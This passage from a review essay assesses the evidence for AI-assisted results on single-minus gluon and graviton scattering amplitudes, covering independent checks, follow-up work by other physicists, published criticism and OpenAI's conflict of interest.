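The product formula for the decay region is almost certainly correct, since three different calculations now give it. The general recursion has less support, although other physicists have confirmed parts of it or of its gluon counterpart. Most public comment has been about the gluon paper, and most of the criticism has concerned novelty and publicity rather than mistakes.

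### Checks by the original team

OpenAI said in its March announcement that the result was checked analytically and against known physical limits. The strongest evidence in the paper is that the Berends–Giele recursion and the Lw(1+∞) symmetry argument, which uses no diagrams, give the same result in the decay region.

The symmetry argument is more useful for confirming the answer than for finding it, because Guevara and colleagues had to know the product formula before they could begin the induction. But the induction would have failed if the guessed formula had been wrong.

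The amplitude must also stay the same when the gravitons are renumbered. Guevara and colleagues state that it does, without giving a proof. This is a nontrivial test of the recursion because the recursion treats graviton n differently from the rest. The test is most demanding when there are contact terms. The earlier example with five gravitons, two of them incoming, passed.

Soft limits are easy to check for four gravitons with the symmetric formula from earlier,

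M(1234) = ½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| ).

Let the energy of graviton 3 go to zero. Momentum conservation for the other three makes |[12]|, |[24]| and |[14]| equal, so we can take out a common factor:

M(1234) → |[12]| × ½ ( |[34]| + |[13]| + |[23]| ).

This is the three-graviton amplitude times the soft factor, as Weinberg's theorem requires. It holds for all half-collinear momenta, not only for decays.

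These last two tests are weak on their own, since GPT-5.2 Pro's first, incorrect formula passed the versions of them in the user's prompt.

### Versions and publication

The team posted a second version of the paper on 9 March 2026, five days after the first. It still contains the small errors mentioned in earlier sections about the growth in the number of terms, the kinks and the reference spinor. None changes an amplitude, but a careful referee would probably have caught at least one.

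There is no sign that a journal has published either paper. *Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, 2026), which appeared in October and was revised in November, gives journal details for many of the other works it cites but lists both single-minus papers only as preprints.

In the graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues thank several leading specialists for discussions: Nima Arkani-Hamed, Freddy Cachazo, Juan Maldacena, Mark Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. Spradlin and Volovich co-wrote the 2004 paper that anticipated where the gluon amplitudes are nonzero and the 2010 paper on the tree formula for MHV gravitons. The acknowledgment does not mean that any of them checked the calculation.

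### A check from matrix theory

Maldacena later joined three of the original authors, Guevara, Lupsasca and Strominger, to calculate the amplitudes in a theory that doesn't have gravitons as basic ingredients. That theory is the quantum mechanics of very large matrices. Under the BFSS conjecture, named after Banks, Fischler, Shenker and Susskind, it gives the scattering amplitudes of M-theory, a proposed eleven-dimensional theory that would unify the different string theories. Direct tests of the conjecture are usually too difficult, but supersymmetry makes a few amplitudes manageable, including the half-collinear ones.

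In the matrix-theory paper, Guevara and colleagues roll up two of the eleven dimensions into circles. Momentum around a circle is a whole-number multiple of a fixed unit, so each graviton i has two integers, N_i and n_i, in place of ω_i and ω_i z̃_i. Up to a constant and a sign, the square bracket [ij] becomes N_i n_j − N_j n_i.

The scattering problem then turns into a counting problem about a web of strings stretched between D3-branes, which are objects on which strings can end. The count is an index, meaning that some states are added and others subtracted. As the branes move, the index changes only where the web can split into two separate pieces. A known rule gives the change there as the bracket of the two pieces multiplied by the index of each. Moving the branes one at a time takes the web apart and gives one factor at each split.

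Suppose outgoing gravitons 1, 2 and 3 each have N = 1, with n = 0, 1 and 6 respectively. Separating graviton 2 from graviton 3 gives a factor of 6 − 1 = 5. The pair has N = 2 and n = 7, so separating graviton 1 from it gives a factor of |2 × 0 − 1 × 7| = 7. The index is 5 × 7 = 35. In the gravity calculation, the same gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 6, and the product formula also gives (1 + 6) × 5 = 35.

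The authors prove this agreement for any number of gravitons in the decay region, including the numerical factors. They also derive the shift identity from the index, by tracking how the string of a soft graviton can attach to each of the others. This identity was an assumption in the March paper, and because the new derivation works in every chamber, it makes the assumption more plausible outside the decay region too.

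It is a good check because its method has little in common with the original ones, though the authors knew what answer they were looking for. They also assume that a rule established for D3-branes applies to the two-dimensional theory they need, and say that a proof would be interesting. They consider only charges that are not multiples of smaller ones, and leave the direct comparison in other chambers to future work.

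### What others have added

Brandhuber and three colleagues at Queen Mary University of London made the earliest extension within weeks of the graviton paper, constructing supersymmetric versions of both results. One of the four, Congkao Wen, is another author of the 2010 tree formula. They used the stripped gluon amplitude from the February paper without recalculating it, so their work does not check its values. They found that the amplitude respects dual conformal symmetry, which nobody had built into the formula. This is a hidden symmetry of the most supersymmetric gauge theory in four dimensions.

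Serrani and Skvortsov's conversion from gluons to gravitons tests the graviton formula more directly, and it agreed with the product in the earlier five-graviton example. It uses gluon amplitudes as input, so it tests the step from gluons to gravitons but not the gluon results.

*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) gives a separate calculation for four gluons. It starts in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a negative cosmological constant. One can recover a flat-space amplitude there from how a related quantity diverges as the total energy goes to zero. The coefficient of this divergence vanishes for typical momenta, but it reproduces the single-minus amplitude in the February paper when all the angle brackets are zero and one keeps the iε.

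Guevara went further for gluons by describing the amplitude geometrically. If the λ̃ spinors are drawn as arrows placed head to tail, momentum conservation makes them close into a polygon, whose sides may cross. The stripped amplitude assigns an integer to each polygon. For a triangle, the integer is +1 or −1, depending on whether the arrows run clockwise or counterclockwise.

Guevara proves that a few rules determine the number for every other polygon without special coincidences. The rules specify how the number jumps when a corner crosses a side or straightens out, how it changes when one inserts a very short side (the soft theorem), and how it behaves when all the arrows reverse. This matters because one can't check the formula chamber by chamber. Seven gluons have 3,424 chambers, even after grouping those that differ only by a cyclic relabeling.

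A new formula built from knots satisfies the same rules as the old one, so the two must be equal. Guevara and M. Goldstein wrote the derivation in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This first Lean proof shows that the knot formula follows from the rules, but not that gluons obey them. Guevara's November revision adds a second proof, found by GPT-6 Astra, and a Lean formalization of it. The second proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion.

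Guevara also found that many walls in the February formula are spurious, meaning that individual terms jump there but the amplitude doesn't. The formula was correct but more complicated than necessary, which gives some hope of simplifying the general graviton formula too. That formula, for five or more gravitons outside the decay region, still has the least outside support of any part of the March result.

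### Comments on the two papers

The gluon paper drew much public discussion. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Jakub Krys considered how impressive the AI's contribution was and referred readers to David Louapre's more detailed explanation of the physics. Matt von Hippel, a former amplitudes researcher who is now a freelance writer, wrote the longest assessment by someone from the field, the blog post that compared the AI with a student.

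On 4gravitons, von Hippel estimated that OpenAI's internal model had done in twelve hours roughly what an unusually bright student could contribute to a several-month project. He thought the general formula was easy to guess from the simplified cases. He was more interested in the start of the proof, which uses time-ordered perturbation theory, an old method that none of the authors is known for using regularly. He wrote that a student who brought in such an idea would have shown initiative, but that a language model isn't confined to one department.

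The graviton paper drew little response. Von Hippel's post, published nine days after the paper, mentions it only in a parenthesis noting that a transcript exists. OpenAI's announcement quotes no outside physicist. Specialists have responded mainly by citing the paper and building on it.

Miller gives the clearest verdict in a footnote to an August 2026 review, writing that the amplitudes are "not identically zero but are instead distributional". Miller cites the gluon paper, the graviton paper, and the supersymmetric extension by Brandhuber and colleagues. The footnote places the amplitudes on a "2-dimensional subspace" of the momenta that momentum conservation allows. That wording is loose, because the number of extra conditions grows with the number of particles.

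Miller accepts the result here without testing it. Miller is also close to the team, having co-written the 2025 paper on MHV amplitudes with Guevara and Himwich, and the three have another paper forthcoming.

### Do the momenta matter if they cannot occur?

No detector in our spacetime could record half-collinear gravitons. Brandhuber and colleagues reply that the same is true of three-particle amplitudes, which have still been very useful. They add that any statement about the symmetries of scattering is incomplete if it leaves out the distributional part.

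The comparison with three-particle amplitudes is limited. Those amplitudes are important because the BCFW recursion builds larger ones from them, but Brandhuber and colleagues explain that this recursion cannot produce the new amplitudes. It shifts the momenta with a complex parameter and relies on isolated values of that parameter at which an internal line becomes infinite. In the half-collinear regime, the lines are infinite for every value, so there are no isolated values.

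The matrix-theory calculation is a better answer to the objection. It used the amplitudes as a precise test of a conjecture about M-theory that is very hard to test otherwise, and the test did not depend on whether anyone could prepare the gravitons. Von Hippel asked in March whether the gluon result would make it easier to calculate anything people already wanted to know. Nothing published since gives a clear example of such a calculation.

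The abstract of the graviton paper is also imprecise about the momenta. In it, Guevara and colleagues write that the amplitudes are nonzero in Klein space "or for complexified momenta". Brandhuber and colleagues point out that, as an ordinary function of complex momenta, a single-minus tree amplitude with more than three particles is exactly zero. The delta functions appear only after one restricts the complex momenta to a real slice, such as Klein space. The phrase is therefore too broad unless one also specifies the slice.

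### Did specialists already know?

Vasily Sotnikov, commenting on von Hippel's post, argued that the exception "should be hardly a surprise" to people who work with helicity amplitudes. Angle and square brackets are independent once the momenta are complex, which is also why the three-particle amplitude exists. Sotnikov still called the gluon result novel and expected its closed formula to interest specialists.

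Von Hippel answered that one could have guessed the loophole, but probably few people had thought it through. He recalled his own paper giving examples of cube roots in amplitudes. Some referees had told him the cube roots were to be expected, but he kept meeting physicists at conferences who were sure they were impossible. He also asked how closely the new amplitudes are related to the three-particle one.

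The relation is looser than Sotnikov's comment suggests. For three particles, the amplitude is nonzero as an ordinary function of complex momenta. For four or more, independent brackets are not enough, and one also has to keep the iε and look for delta functions. A specialist could therefore have known that the standard proof has a gap without knowing that the amplitudes could be nonzero there. Witten's degree formula pointed to the right momenta, but he still took the amplitudes to vanish.

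### Is the headline too strong?

Sotnikov objected mainly to the presentation. Sotnikov thought the gluon paper's title and a LinkedIn post by one of its authors implied that everyone had been wrong for decades, and hoped that referees would object. Von Hippel was less bothered. He thought it fair to say that people had not expected the result, even if some would have.

Both titles leave out the condition on the momenta, so they sound more dramatic than the results are. The longer texts are more careful. In the gluon announcement, OpenAI limited the claim to a particular "slice" of momenta, and the graviton paper's abstract uses the phrase "often presumed to vanish", whereas the LinkedIn post implied that the belief was general.

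OpenAI's description of the second result as "quantum gravity" is more misleading, because tree amplitudes contain only classical physics. In supergravity, however, the half-collinear amplitudes have no quantum corrections, according to the matrix-theory paper, so the tree-level formula is the complete quantum answer. Any correction would have to contain the products p_i · p_j, which are all zero when the angle brackets vanish. This does not carry over to ordinary gravity, where loops produce single-minus amplitudes even at typical momenta.

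### Does OpenAI's involvement weaken the result?

Lupsasca and Weil worked for OpenAI when the graviton paper appeared, and Lupsasca wrote the company's announcement. In March, Strominger thanked OpenAI for its hospitality, and by August he listed it as one of his affiliations. The company had an obvious interest in its model succeeding.

That is little reason to doubt the formulas. Anyone can check the product by hand for four or five gravitons, and the groups that extended the results did not have to take OpenAI's word for them. Brandhuber and colleagues did most of their calculations with Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and confirmed them all themselves.

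The conflict of interest matters more for claims about the AI. Theoretical physicists rarely record who did what, so von Hippel did not think the gluon authors were deliberately vague about the AI's role. But he considered this custom "entirely inappropriate" for a paper meant to showcase a new technology. He wanted to know the prompt, the cost, whether the model had succeeded on its first try, and how easily other experts could have done the same. The graviton transcript includes many of the prompts, but not the cost or the number of attempts.

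### AI-assisted physics by late 2026

By the end of the year, the March result no longer looked exceptional. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel reported in September that Anthropic had used Claude, at a cost of about $1,000, to solve a problem from his old field, a nine-loop calculation he had mentioned on his blog a month earlier. He called it a "significant next step" in an existing research program, but not much evidence about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, because the method was already known and another group had obtained most of the result with far less AI. (Anthropic paid him to write about it on its website, but he says the opinions are his own.) An automated research system produced the first version of Guevara's knot formula, but it was wrong and Guevara had to repair it. Jonathan Oppenheim was harsher about a November paper, written by a Stanford physicist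 with GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to quantize gravity. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he used a group of Claude agents to compare the paper with 21 known obstacles, and they found that it overcame only one, which was minor. He warned that physicists have nothing like Lean for sorting good theories from bad. Lean can check that a formula follows from its assumptions, as it did for gluons, but not that the assumptions are true of nature. The single-minus graviton paper is much closer to the nine-loop calculation than to a theory of quantum gravity, because GPT-5.2 Pro extended a known method, found a useful special case, and produced a formula that people could check.
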